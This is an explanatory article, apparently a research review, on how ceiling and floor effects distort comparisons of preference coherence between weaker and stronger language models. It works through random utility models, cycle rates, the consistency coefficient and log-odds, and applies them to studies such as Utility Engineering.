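# Ceiling and floor effects when comparing the coherence of weaker and stronger AI models

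## What does a coherence test measure, and what are ceiling and floor effects?

A coherence test checks whether a model's choices or answers agree with one another, whatever their content. Researchers give these tests to large language models to see whether the models have anything like stable preferences, and whether bigger models have more stable ones. Such comparisons have an old measurement problem. If the questions are very easy, all the models get nearly perfect scores, and if the questions are very hard, all of them score near chance.

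Suppose a researcher asks a weak model and a strong model twenty times each whether they would rather win or lose 10 dollars. Both choose to win every time. The researcher then asks which of two charities should get a donation, where the charities do almost the same work at almost the same cost. Each model picks each charity about ten times. The two models' consistency scores match on each question, but this doesn't show that the models are equally coherent. The researcher didn't ask a moderately hard question, on which the strong model might well have kept giving the same answer while the weak model's answers varied.

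### Choices without right answers

Both questions are forced choices, meaning the model must pick one of two options and may not call them equal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this format in *Utility Engineering*, a paper best known for the claim that larger models have more coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive $10" and "You receive a kayak", and showed them in pairs to 23 models. The models had to say which state of the world they would prefer, replying with only "A" or "B".

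A model may answer differently when asked the same question again. This random variation is called choice noise. Mazeika and colleagues represent it with a random utility model, in which each outcome's value is drawn afresh from a bell curve and the AI chooses the outcome with the higher draw. How often it chooses one outcome over the other depends on the preference gap, the distance between the centres of the two curves, relative to the curves' width. Noise hardly affects the choice when this gap is wide, but determines it when the gap is narrow.

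Collier, Liu and Shareghi (2022), in *On Reality and the Limits of Language Data*, asked models several hundred questions that have right answers, such as "Is coal shinier than aluminium foil?" On tasks like these, a researcher can measure both accuracy and error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that changes from one attempt to the next. But preferring a kayak to a horse is not a mistake, so a researcher can check only whether the model keeps to that preference and whether its preferences fit together. The usual standard, from decision theory, has two conditions. Completeness means that, for any two outcomes, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. If preferences meet both conditions, one can give every outcome a number such that the preferred outcome always has the higher number.

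A test that scores consistency instead of accuracy can miss bias. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had language models decide, two cases at a time, which household should get housing first or which emergency patient a doctor should see first. Their consistency measure is attractive because it needs no correct ranking to compare against, but for the same reason it cannot detect a judge that is consistently biased. For example, a model that always chose the household whose name came first alphabetically would get a perfect score.

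Most studies order models from weak to strong by scale, meaning the number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training. Scale is a convenient but imperfect stand-in for capability. Collier and colleagues tested models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They list both text-Davinci-002 and ChatGPT at 175 billion, yet ChatGPT, whose developers had added data selection and reinforcement learning, did far better on questions about the qualities of objects.

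### What a coin would score

Repeat agreement is the probability that two independent answers to the same question are the same. If a model picks option A with probability p, both answers are A with probability p² and both are B with probability (1 − p)², so

repeat agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

A model that chooses between A and B at random has p = ½, so it scores ¼ + ¼, or 50%. This chance level is also the lowest value the formula can give, since any lean towards A or B raises the sum. A model that picks A nine times in ten agrees with itself 82% of the time.

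The repeats need to be independent. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, and Collier and colleagues set it to 0, which switches the randomness off. At that setting a model should give the same answer each time it is asked a question, even when choosing between near-identical charities, so its perfect agreement across repeats would show very little about its preferences. To learn from repeats, a researcher has to leave some randomness in, or vary the wording or the order of the options each time.

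Repeat agreement concerns one question at a time. Testing whether answers to different questions fit together requires at least three options and three questions: A against B, B against C, and C against A. Each question has two possible results, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes. Two of these are preference cycles, which no ranking fits: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or all three results reversed. The other six match the six ways of ranking three options. If each choice is a coin flip, all eight outcomes are equally likely, so the chance of a cycle is 2/8, or 25%.

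Cycle rates between those of a coin and a perfect chooser are easy to misread. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) considers a simple case in which the better of two options wins every comparison with the same probability p. Its result implies that the share of triples that form cycles is p(1 − p). That is 25% for a coin and 9% for a chooser with p = 0.9, so a cycle rate that sounds respectable can come from a chooser that gets one comparison in ten backwards. The assumption of a constant p is unrealistic, because most choosers make more mistakes on close pairs, but it gives a rough sense of the numbers.

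A model can also do well on one of the two measures and badly on the other. Pokharel and colleagues describe a method that shuffles the options at random and then answers every question according to that shuffle. It never produces a cycle within a run, but the next run may contradict it completely. Conversely, a chooser could go round the same cycle every time, with perfect repeat agreement and no possible ranking. Their data show a milder difference. Of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a Llama model had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, while a Qwen model had the most stable final rankings from run to run on all four and the most cycles on three. Stability of a final ranking is not quite the same as repeat agreement, and three models of about equal size can't show the effect of scale. Still, someone who reported only one of the two measures could have called either model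 the more consistent, depending on the measure.

### Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient

Counting cycles is much older than language models. Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, proposed it as a check on human judges who compare things two at a time. They called a cycle among three options a circular triad, and they turned the count into a score, the coefficient of consistence, written ζ (zeta). With d circular triads among n options,

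ζ = 1 − 24d / (n³ − n) if n is odd, and ζ = 1 − 24d / (n³ − 4n) if n is even.

The fraction is the number of cycles divided by the maximum possible for n options. A score of 1 means no cycles, and a score of 0 means the maximum number.

A judge might rank five charities in the order A to E but make one slip, preferring E to A. Nine of the ten pairwise answers then fit the ranking. The slip creates three cycles, because A beats B, C and D, each of which beats E, which beats A. Five options allow at most (125 − 5)/24 = 5 cycles, so ζ = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If the slip is between D and E instead, the answers all fit the ranking A, B, C, E, D, so there are no cycles and ζ = 1. The coefficient therefore falls sharply for a reversal between distant options and not at all for a single reversal between neighbours, even though choice noise mostly reverses neighbours.

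The chance level of ζ needs care too. A coin gives 25% cycles whatever the number of options, but the largest possible number of cycles changes with n, and the coefficient changes with it. The formulas that Pokharel and colleagues set out give these values:

| Options | Sets of three | Most cycles possible | Cycles expected from a coin | ζ expected from a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
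| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 120 | 40 | 30 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 4,060 | 1,120 | 1,015 | 0.09 |

A coefficient of 0.5 is therefore what random choices would average with five options, but it is well above chance with thirty. Anyone comparing coefficients between studies has to check the number of options first.

Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, remarked that Kendall and Babington Smith justified counting cycles of three only by simplicity and convenience. This matters less than it may seem, because every longer cycle in a full set of comparisons contains a cycle of three, as Chatterjee and Bhattacharya point out. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) raises a more practical concern. Its simulations adapted the count to comparisons that record how strongly one option wins. The adapted test had limited power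 to detect data that no ranking fits, because it checks only small local groups, so a low cycle count is weaker evidence of coherence than it may seem.

The 1940 coefficient also fails when a judge may answer "equal". *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (Kułakowski, 2017) shows that four options can then produce four inconsistent triads, while the formula allows at most two. Forced choice avoids this problem by ruling out ties. Kułakowski quotes older advice that a judge who cannot decide should "toss a mental coin", and a model that is indifferent between two charities can do little else. Its answers will look random, even though indifference is not incoherent.

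### Ceiling and floor effects

A ceiling effect occurs when scores bunch at the top of a measure, so that real differences no longer show. A floor effect is the same thing at the bottom. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, formalize the idea: as a score nears the limit of its scale, the same improvement in the underlying quantity moves it less and less, and at the limit not at all. On the logit scale, one of the curves they use as an example, an improvement that lifts a score from 50% to 73% would lift a score of 98% only to about 99.3%, a change that would be hard to detect with twenty repeats of a question.

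The floor on a coherence test is the chance level, not zero. For repeat agreement, the range that matters is from 50% at the floor to 100% at the ceiling. Fewer cycles mean more coherence, so for cycles the range is from 25% at the floor to 0% at the ceiling.

Psychometrics, the study of mental and behavioural measurement, has a rule of thumb for how much bunching is too much. *A Thai version of the Michigan hand questionnaire (Thai MHQ)*, a study of a form for patients with hand problems, counts a ceiling or floor effect as present if more than 15% of patients have the highest or the lowest possible score. Patients who share one of these scores can't be told apart by it, and the form can't show whether they improve or get worse beyond that point. The 15% figure is a convention, and *Investigation of causes of ceiling effects on working alliance measures* instead finds a ceiling effect where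 the average score lies within one to two standard deviations of the top.

Collier and colleagues applied the 15% rule to a yes/no test taken by 61 human participants, with chance level as the floor. The test as a whole passed, but three of its sixteen question types had a ceiling effect, including questions about size and about cause and effect, and questions about the parts of things had a floor effect. An average over many questions can therefore be acceptable even when some of them don't distinguish between participants. The rule is awkward to apply to models, because a comparison may include only three of them, or 23. It is probably more informative to count the questions that every model answers with perfect consistency and those on which every model performs at chance.

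When two groups score equally at a ceiling, there may or may not be a real difference between them. Šimkovic and Träuble describe a dispute over a 2008 study by Schnall, in which people who had read words about cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly. A replication found no difference between the groups. Schnall replied that so many people in both groups had given the maximum rating that no difference could have appeared. The replicators disagreed, and other researchers added at least four more kinds of analysis. In one simulation, the replication had a 70 to 84% chance of detecting the original effect despite the bunching at the maximum. In Šimkovic and Träuble's own simulations, bunching also distorted the tests that researchers use to declare two groups equivalent, so those tests may not settle the question.

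### Why a choice is hard

So far "hard" has meant that the options are close in value. Researchers suspected early on that this closeness causes cycles, and *Intransivity on paired-comparisons instruments* reports earlier work that tied cycles to the psychological or physical distance between the objects. Pokharel and colleagues cite a similar finding for language models acting as judges, which contradict themselves more when the texts they compare are close in quality. The choice between near-identical charities is hard in this sense for anyone who cares about what charities achieve, and it is not necessarily easier for a more capable chooser.

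A choice can also be hard because the model does not understand the text. *Axiomatizations of inconsistency indices for triads* (2018) notes that human decision makers may contradict themselves because they have not understood what the questioner wants. One event in *Utility Engineering* is the Federal Reserve raising interest rates to combat inflation. A small model with a poor grasp of central banking may answer at random there, even if it would have a firm view of the consequences once someone explained them. Mazeika and colleagues checked whether language affects the results by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the same choices in seven languages, and the resulting rankings agreed closely. This is reassuring for those two models, but much weaker ones may still misunderstand the text.

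A model may also choose inconsistently when the options are clearly worded and one is much better, if finding the better one takes a long computation. Suppose we offer a model either $90,000 or 487 times 213 dollars. The second offer is worth $103,731, almost $14,000 more, but a model that cannot multiply reliably will waver between the two even if it firmly prefers more money.

Neither the 1940 formula nor a table of repeat agreement distinguishes these cases, but different things would help in each. Stating the product makes the multiplication question easy, and explaining the interest rate rise may do the same for a model that knew too little about it. More explanation may not separate two charities that the model values almost equally. A fixed list of questions can therefore be much harder for a weak model than for a strong one, even if both have the same preferences with the same gaps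 between them.

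## Why does the difference between a weak and a strong model vanish on very easy and very hard choices?

Suppose two models agree on the value of every option, but the weaker one chooses with twice as much noise. A coherence test shows more or less of this difference depending on the preference gap between the options, and we can use the random utility model to calculate how much.

### From a preference gap to a score

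The values that a model draws for options A and B each come from a bell curve, and the difference between them follows a bell curve too. Its centre is the preference gap, and if the two options' curves have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, its standard deviation is √(σ₁² + σ₂²). Call this last quantity the noise. The model picks the less valued option whenever the difference falls below zero, so if A is the more valued,

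P(A over B) = Φ(gap / noise).

Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from its centre. It gives 50% at 0, 84% at 1, 97.7% at 2 and 99.9% at 3. Moving from 0 to 1 adds 34 percentage points, but moving from 2 to 3 adds only about two.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve language models to choose between investment portfolios by replying with one letter. A model scores every possible reply and then draws one at random, with higher-scoring replies more likely. Buchanan and Foster prove that this procedure is exactly a random utility model. The noise has a slightly different shape from a bell curve, and temperature sets its size. The proof covers only answers given in a single token, the unit in which a model writes text, with no reasoning beforehand.

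Repeat agreement, p² + (1 − p)², also equals ½ + 2(p − ½)², a form that will matter near the floor. For cycles, take three options in descending order of value and let p₁₂ be the probability that the first beats the second, and so on. Then

P(cycle) = p₁₂ · p₂₃ · (1 − p₁₃) + (1 − p₁₂)(1 − p₂₃) · p₁₃.

The two products are the chances of the two possible cycles. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the model draws new values for each question. If it drew three values once and kept them, they would always form a ranking, so there would be no cycles.

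### The same difference at three levels of difficulty

Let the strong model have noise 1 and the weak model noise 2, and let three options lie at equal distances, so that the gap between the outer two is twice the gap between neighbours. With a gap of 1.5, the weak model picks the better of two neighbours with probability Φ(0.75), or 77.3%, and the better of the outer two with probability Φ(1.5), or 93.3%. Its cycle rate is 0.773 × 0.773 × 0.067 + 0.227 × 0.227 × 0.933, which comes to 8.8%. The same calculation for both models at three gaps gives this table, in which repeat agreement refers to neighbouring options:

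| Gap between neighbours | Repeat agreement, strong | Repeat agreement, weak | Cycles, strong | Cycles, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (very easy) | 100% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.5 (moderate) | 87.5% | 64.9% | 0.6% | 8.8% |
| 0.1 (very hard) | 50.3% | 50.1% | 24.5% | 24.9% |

The weak model is twice as noisy in every row, but a researcher could see this only in the middle row. At a gap of 6, even doubled noise almost never reverses a choice. At a gap of 0.1, both models' noise is so much larger than the gap that it determines nearly every choice.

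A large enough experiment would find a real difference in the outer rows. At a gap of 6, the weak model picks the worse option about once in 740 tries. At a gap of 0.1, the strong model picks the better option 54% of the time and the weak model 52%. Separating those two rates by two standard errors takes about 5,000 repeats of the question per model, whereas about 40 are enough at a gap of 1.5. Near the floor, the difference is even smaller in repeat agreement, which depends on the square of the distance from 50%. The two-percentage-point difference in choices becomes a difference of about a quarter of a point in the agreement score.

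For these two models, the difference in repeat agreement is largest at a gap of about 1.7, where it reaches 23 points. If their noise were 10 and 20, the difference would be largest at a gap of about 17. Whether a question is moderately hard therefore depends on the models, which is why some researchers choose questions to suit the models they compare.

The formula predicts a 50/50 split between identical options, but many real models tend to pick a particular letter, which affects the bottom row. When Buchanan and Foster offered GPT-4o two identical portfolios, it chose one label more than 99% of the time. On a fixed prompt, such a model would give the same answer almost every time, even with no preference between the options. Mazeika and colleagues routinely show each pair in both orders and pool the answers, which brings the split back to 50/50.

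### The average depends on the mix of questions

Studies usually report one average over many questions, and that average depends on which questions are included. Suppose a list has 90 very easy questions and 10 moderate ones, with gaps of 6 and 1.5. The strong model's average repeat agreement is 98.8% and the weak model's is 96.3%, a difference of 2.5 points. With 10 very easy questions and 90 moderate ones, the averages are 88.8% and 68.4%, a difference of more than 20 points. With 90 very hard questions and 10 moderate ones, the difference is 2.5 points again. The weak model's score on the first list (96.3%) is also higher than the strong model's on the second (88.8%), so scores from studies with different lists are weak evidence of which model is more coherent.

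The mix of easy and hard choices affects the shape of a trend as well as its size. Suppose four models of increasing scale have noise of 4, 2, 1 and ½, so that noise halves at every step. At a gap of 6, their repeat agreement is 87.5%, 99.7%, 100% and 100%, which looks like early progress followed by a plateau. At a gap of 1.5, it is 54.3%, 64.9%, 87.5% and 99.7%, which looks like a slow start followed by rapid improvement.

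A researcher may not fully control the mix of easy and hard pairs. Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them would be expensive, so they use a procedure that keeps selecting the pairs likely to be most informative. Which pairs are informative depends on the model. Buchanan and Foster plan their questions with a formula that gives each question a weight of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model picks a given option. The weight is 0.25 at a 50/50 split, 0.09 when the model picks one option 90% of the time, and close to zero when it always picks the same one. The formula multiplies this weight by the squared difference between the options, so questions about near-identical options also provide little information about noise. With a single attribute, the product peaks where the model picks the better option about 92% of the time. A procedure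 that selects informative pairs may therefore give each model a different list, and the raw average over those pairs would then reflect the selection as well as the model. The selection affects fitted values for the outcomes less, because the fit accounts for which pairs the model was given.

### Majority votes push scores towards the ceiling

Researchers often ask a question many times and count only the option the model chose most often, which makes the test easier. At a gap of 1.5, the weak model picks the better option in 77.3% of single answers, but the majority of 25 answers favours that option 99.9% of the time. Two such majorities agree in 99.7% of cases, and the cycle rate falls from 8.8% to about two in a million.

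Those are nearly the figures for a gap of 6. In this example, a vote of 25 affects both models much as dividing their noise by four would, so the row that separated them no longer does. Voting helps a little on very hard questions. At a gap of 0.1, it raises repeat agreement from 50.3% to about 55% for the strong model and from 50.1% to about 51% for the weak one.

Buchanan and Foster's transitivity score can hide differences between models because it depends only on which option of each pair a model favours overall. For the Claude and GPT models, they estimated this from 25 answers per pair. For models with public weights, they read it from the internal scores, which amounts to a majority vote over unlimited answers. They scored only sets of three choices in which the first two implied an answer to the third, so random answers would score 50%. Eleven of the twelve models scored at least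 95.7%, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 85.7%. On a second test, whether a model favours a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve scored 100%.

Yet the same models differ greatly in how firmly they choose. Buchanan and Foster estimate a parameter κ (kappa), which measures how much a model's internal scores change when one portfolio becomes more valuable to it. κ is 1.482 for Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) and 0.039 for Llama 3.1 (8 billion), a ratio of 38 to 1. If one portfolio were better by the equivalent of ten percentage points of return, Gemma would almost always choose it, while Llama would choose it only about 60% of the time, at the study's temperature and ignoring any tendency to favor one answer letter. But Llama's transitivity score is 99.4% and Gemma's is 96.8%, so the transitivity scores alone don't show that Llama's individual answers are much less reliable.

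A vote is the right measure for testing whether a model's overall tendencies form a ranking, which they may do even if each answer is unreliable. A user who asks once and acts on the answer has more reason to care about single choices.

### Percentages, log-odds and removable interactions

The worked example might tempt a researcher to conclude that scale matters more on moderate questions than on easy ones. In statistics this is called an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Whether there is an interaction here depends on the units. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), are a common alternative to percentages. They are 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, and they have no upper limit. The table below uses the probability of picking the better of two neighbours:

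| Gap | Strong | Weak | Difference in percentage points | Difference in log-odds | Ratio of the two values of gap/noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 14.1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 77.3% | 16.0 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 54.0% | 52.0% | 2.0 | 0.08 | 2 |

The stronger model's advantage is largest on moderately difficult questions when measured in percentage points, but largest on the easiest questions when measured in log-odds. When measured as the logarithm of gap/noise, the advantage is the same at every level of difficulty, so the interaction between model strength and difficulty disappears.

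Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered an imaginary memory experiment in which the share of correct answers falls faster in one condition than in a second between 5 and 20 seconds. The share of correct answers is only a sign of how much information remains in memory, so a faster fall doesn't necessarily mean that people forget faster. Loftus drew four curves that might connect the two measures. Under two of them, forgetting was faster in the first condition, under the third it was equally fast in both, and under the fourth it was slower in the first.

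An interaction is called removable if a change of units that keeps scores in the same order can eliminate it. Loftus's rule is that if we know only that the score rises with the hidden quantity, we can interpret an interaction only when the lines on the graph cross. Knowing that the curve is S-shaped, as Φ is, doesn't relax the rule. If the weak model were more consistent than the strong one on hard questions and less consistent on easy ones, the lines would cross and the interaction would not be removable. If the strong model is ahead at every difficulty, but by different amounts, the interaction is removable.

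*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) discusses graphs in which the lines touch without crossing, as they would if two models tied at the ceiling on easy questions and differed on moderate ones. If the tied scores are exactly equal, no change of units can remove this interaction, because equal scores stay equal in any units. But a test has very little power to detect small differences near the ceiling or at chance, so it can't establish that the scores are exactly equal. The paper therefore calls such interactions "borderline nonremovable" and warns against establishing one by including a condition that is too easy or too hard. It also reports a check of every article in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, which found 66 significant interactions between two factors with two levels each. Only four of them had lines that crossed.

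Even when the lines cross, some effects may not be safe to interpret. An experiment with two factors at two levels each gives three effects, one for each factor and one for their interaction. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) argue in *Buy three but get only two* that the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable.

In research on attention, people often miss the second of two targets shown in quick succession, a lapse called the attentional blink. Experiments disagreed on whether a harder first target makes the lapse worse. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* reports that in every experiment that found an effect, the scores for the different levels of difficulty converged near 100%. In the experiments that found none, the scores formed roughly parallel lines. The apparent effect of difficulty may therefore have come from the ceiling.

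The choice between percentage points and log-odds depends on what a researcher wants to know. In a simulated example from Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, a mentoring programme cuts the share of remote employees who quit from 4.5% to 1.1%, and the share of on-site employees who quit from 46.0% to 32.1%. The drop in percentage points is much larger on site (13.9 against 3.4), but the drop in log-odds is larger for remote employees. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible should look at percentage points, while one that wants to know how much the programme changes employees' underlying wish to leave has reason to prefer log-odds. Rohrer and Arslan recommend stating the assumption behind the choice and reporting the results in both forms.

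The same advice applies to coherence tests. Percentages are the right measure of how often users will get contradictory answers, but measuring how noisy the model is requires a scale closer to gap/noise. Changing the scale can't recover information that the test never collected, though. A model that picks the same option 20 times out of 20 has infinite observed log-odds, whether its true rate is 99% or 99.9999%. The difference of 14.1 in the table also depends heavily on assuming a bell curve, because it requires the strong model to choose wrongly about once in a billion tries, which nobody could check.

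### Stronger preferences or less noise?

So far, both models have had the same gaps but different noise. Every probability in the tables would stay the same if both models had noise 1 and the weak model's gaps were half as large (3, 0.75 and 0.05, against 6, 1.5 and 0.1 for the strong model), because Φ depends only on gap divided by noise. Repeating the comparisons or adding more of the same kind would not show whether the weak model has more noise or smaller gaps.

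This holds for random utility models in general. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, part of the manual for a statistical program, gives the example of two choosers who differ only in that one's preferences and noise are all multiplied by the same constant. Both make each choice with the same probability. The statistical model that Mazeika and colleagues fit has the same limitation, even though it estimates a separate variance for each outcome. Those variances can show that an AI model is less settled about one outcome than another, but multiplying all the average values and standard deviations by three would leave the fit unchanged, so whoever fits the model has to set the overall scale by convention.

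This is a serious limitation for measuring coherence. A model could get 64.9% in the middle row because it is nearly indifferent between most outcomes, or because it has firm preferences but often chooses against them. The first model hasn't contradicted itself in any interesting sense, while the second seems to have a defect. A larger model's higher score there could mean that it follows its preferences more reliably or that it has stronger ones.

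Buchanan and Foster show that answers alone reveal only κ divided by temperature, but a researcher who sets the temperature can work out κ. They estimate κ at 0.039 for the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and 0.162 for the one with 70 billion. At a temperature of 4, the larger model would respond to a higher return about as weakly as the smaller one does at a temperature of 1. Both ran at 1, so the difference must come from their internal scores rather than the random draw. The smaller model may give less weight to returns, or it may interpret the figures less accurately and so give the two options similar scores.

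Some features of a model's preferences don't depend on the overall strength of its responses. Buchanan and Foster measure risk aversion as the weight a model gives to risk relative to return. Noise weakens the response to both in the same proportion, so it cancels out of the ratio. They can therefore report that the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3 is nearly four times as risk-averse as the Qwen 3 model of the same size without establishing which is noisier.

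## What have preference tests found across model sizes, and where do scores bunch at the top?

Mazeika and colleagues released *Utility Engineering* in February 2025 and presented it at the NeurIPS conference later that year. They usually asked each question ten times, at a temperature of 1. They count 23 models in the text, 18 of them with public weights, but list 33 in an appendix, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to a Llama model with 405 billion. Most of the graphs order the models by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, rather than by parameter count.

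Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models chose more confidently, meaning that their answers to a pair, pooled over both orders, were further from an even split. The rate of cycles among randomly sampled sets of three outcomes also fell steeply with scale, to below 1% for the largest models, whereas coin flips would give 25%. The bell-curve version of the random utility model, usually called a Thurstonian model, also fitted larger models better. The researchers tested the fit by checking whether it predicted which option an AI model chose more often in pairs they had left out. They conclude that language models form increasingly coherent value systems as they grow.

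### How many of the choices were easy?

Mazeika and colleagues do not report the distribution of preference gaps. Some gaps must have been wide, since the outcomes include $10 and $500,000, as well as a free kayak and an asteroid that devastates the Earth.

The random utility model gives a rough idea of the rest. Suppose that the outcomes' average values follow a bell curve. Call its standard deviation the spread, and let s be the spread divided by the noise. A researcher draws three outcomes at random and gets one answer for each pair. Going round the triple, each answer depends on the difference between two values plus fresh noise, and any two of these quantities have a correlation of −s²/(2s² + 1). A cycle occurs when all three have the same sign, so

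P(cycle) = ¼ − (3/2π) · arcsin(s² / (2s² + 1)).

Under the same assumptions, the share of single answers that match the true ranking is 1 − arctan(1/(s√2))/π. The last column of this table counts a pair as very easy if its gap is more than three times the noise:

| Spread / noise | Cycles | Answers that match the ranking | Very easy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.0% | 69.6% | 0% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 80.4% | 3% |
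| 2 | 3.0% | 89.2% | 29% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 94.4% | 60% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 97.2% | 79% |

At a cycle rate of 1%, the spread is about 3.6 times the noise, and 56% of random pairs would be very easy. Near that point, halving the noise lowers the cycle rate by less than one percentage point. Mazeika and colleagues plot the logarithm of the rate, which keeps such differences visible if the sample is large enough to catch rare cycles.

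The calculation assumes one answer per pair. If the researchers instead counted cycles among majority choices, a much smaller spread would be enough to give a cycle rate below 1%. Taking the majority of 25 answers is much like dividing the noise by four, so a spread about equal to the noise could be enough, and only about 3% of pairs would then be very easy for a model answering once. The paper refers readers to an appendix for how it sampled triples, but that appendix does not describe it. The share of very easy pairs for the largest models could therefore be small or more than half.

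Adaptive pair selection makes the test harder by giving each AI model more close pairs than a random list would contain. The procedure first fits the utility model to comparisons of random pairs, then repeatedly selects pairs of outcomes that have close fitted values and few comparisons so far.

A cycle rate below 1% would be remarkable if the triples contained only close pairs. With a spread of four times the noise, the closest tenth of pairs have gaps of at most 0.7 times the noise. Single answers about three outcomes that close together would form cycles at least 18% of the time. The low rate therefore probably reflects wide gaps, pooled answers or both. An optional last step in the procedure also fills in confident predictions for pairs that nobody asked about. Predictions from a single ranking can't form a cycle, so including them in the triples would lower the rate. The paper doesn't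 report whether the triples included them.

Later studies that use the same kind of utility model have handled pair selection differently. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) avoided selection by asking about all 10,296 pairs of its 144 scenarios, ten times each. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) kept adaptive selection, with 12,500 comparisons among 500 items, but resampled the same pairs for every model when it compared their scores, which removes differences in the mix of questions.

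### Did the weak models understand the questions?

A model with a low MMLU score probably knows little about subjects such as economics and law, which many of the outcomes concern. A graph of coherence against MMLU therefore can't distinguish unsettled preferences from poor comprehension of the outcomes.

This is harder to settle because a model may pick the same letter whichever order the options come in, and pooling the two orders turns that into an even split. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models do this to express indifference. GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when the choice was between $3,000 and a car, but it always chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and always chose the car when the sum was $1,000. The researchers also found that pooling the orders made the utility model fit better for a wide range of AI models, as one would expect if models pick the same letter mostly when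 the outcomes are of similar value.

The GPT-4o example is convincing for that model, but a much weaker model might answer "A" because it can't compare the two options at all, and pooling would make it look indifferent too. Changing the sum of money would help distinguish indifference from confusion, since an indifferent model should switch and a confused one may not. The paper shows this test only for GPT-4o. Its checks with altered spelling, different answer labels and long, irrelevant software logs cover GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

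Mazeika and colleagues' interpretation still has a good deal of support. The largest models rank these outcomes with few contradictions, and that finding would hold even if the questions were easy or the small models were confused. Scores on some of the other tests were well below any ceiling. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, and smaller models did so less often. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict utilities from a model's internal activations, and these worked better in larger models. A ceiling effect is unlikely to have produced either trend, though better comprehension could have contributed to both.

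### Seven recent models within about two points

Among more recent models, the fit of the utility model leaves little room for differences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models write better essays or translations when success would bring about an outcome that they prefer, and found no reliable effect. To set up that experiment, they first measured the preferences of seven models in four domains. They held out 5% of the pairs in each domain, fitted utilities to an adaptive sample of the rest, and checked how often the fit predicted the held-out choices:

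| Model | Religions | Animals | Countries | Policies | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.976 | 0.925 | 0.944 | 0.889 | 0.934 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.977 | 0.940 | 0.937 | 0.889 | 0.936 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.983 | 0.959 | 0.891 | 0.919 | 0.938 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.987 | 0.917 | 0.948 | 0.919 | 0.943 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.931 | 0.958 | 0.951 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.983 | 0.949 | 0.952 | 0.928 | 0.953 |
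| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.993 | 0.955 | 0.935 | 0.941 | 0.956 |

The means differ by only 2.2 percentage points, and a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters is only 0.2 points apart from the far larger DeepSeek V3.2. The held-out sets contain 459 to 701 pairs, so by a rough calculation the standard error of each mean is about half a percentage point. The 0.2-point difference could therefore easily be due to chance.

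Models with these similar scores could still differ in coherence. In the calculation above, an accuracy of 93.4% corresponds to a spread of about 3.4 times the noise, and 95.6% to about 5.1 times, so the highest-scoring model could be choosing with a third less noise than the lowest-scoring one. This estimate is rough because Zhou and Ackerman set the temperature to 0 for these questions, so the noise would come mostly from quirks in how a model responds to particular pairs, not from random draws.

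The wording of the outcomes probably explains much of the bunching. In three of the domains, each outcome is a number of lives saved, such as 1,000 people of a given religion or 60 giant pandas, so for any model that prefers to save more lives, many pairs have a wide gap in utility. Zhou and Ackerman found that, within each religion, species and country, the rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility averaged 0.9998.

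The policy proposals have no such numbers, and accuracies on them range over 6.9 points, compared with 2.4 for religions. Qwen3.6 Plus is 1.6 points ahead of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on religions and 5.2 points ahead on policies. A ceiling on the easier domain would produce this pattern, but this is one comparison picked from many, between models of different generations. DeepSeek V3.2 still only ties with the small Qwen model on policies, so the harder domain doesn't rank the models strictly by size.

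The bunching did not undermine the study, because Zhou and Ackerman needed to know only that each model had a usable ranking, and they set the threshold for that at 0.85.

### A test with seven-step ladders

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, challenge the link between coherence and scale. They argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices proves little, and that a better test is whether a preference carries over to new cases. For example, if a model prefers A to B, it should normally prefer an improved version of A to B.

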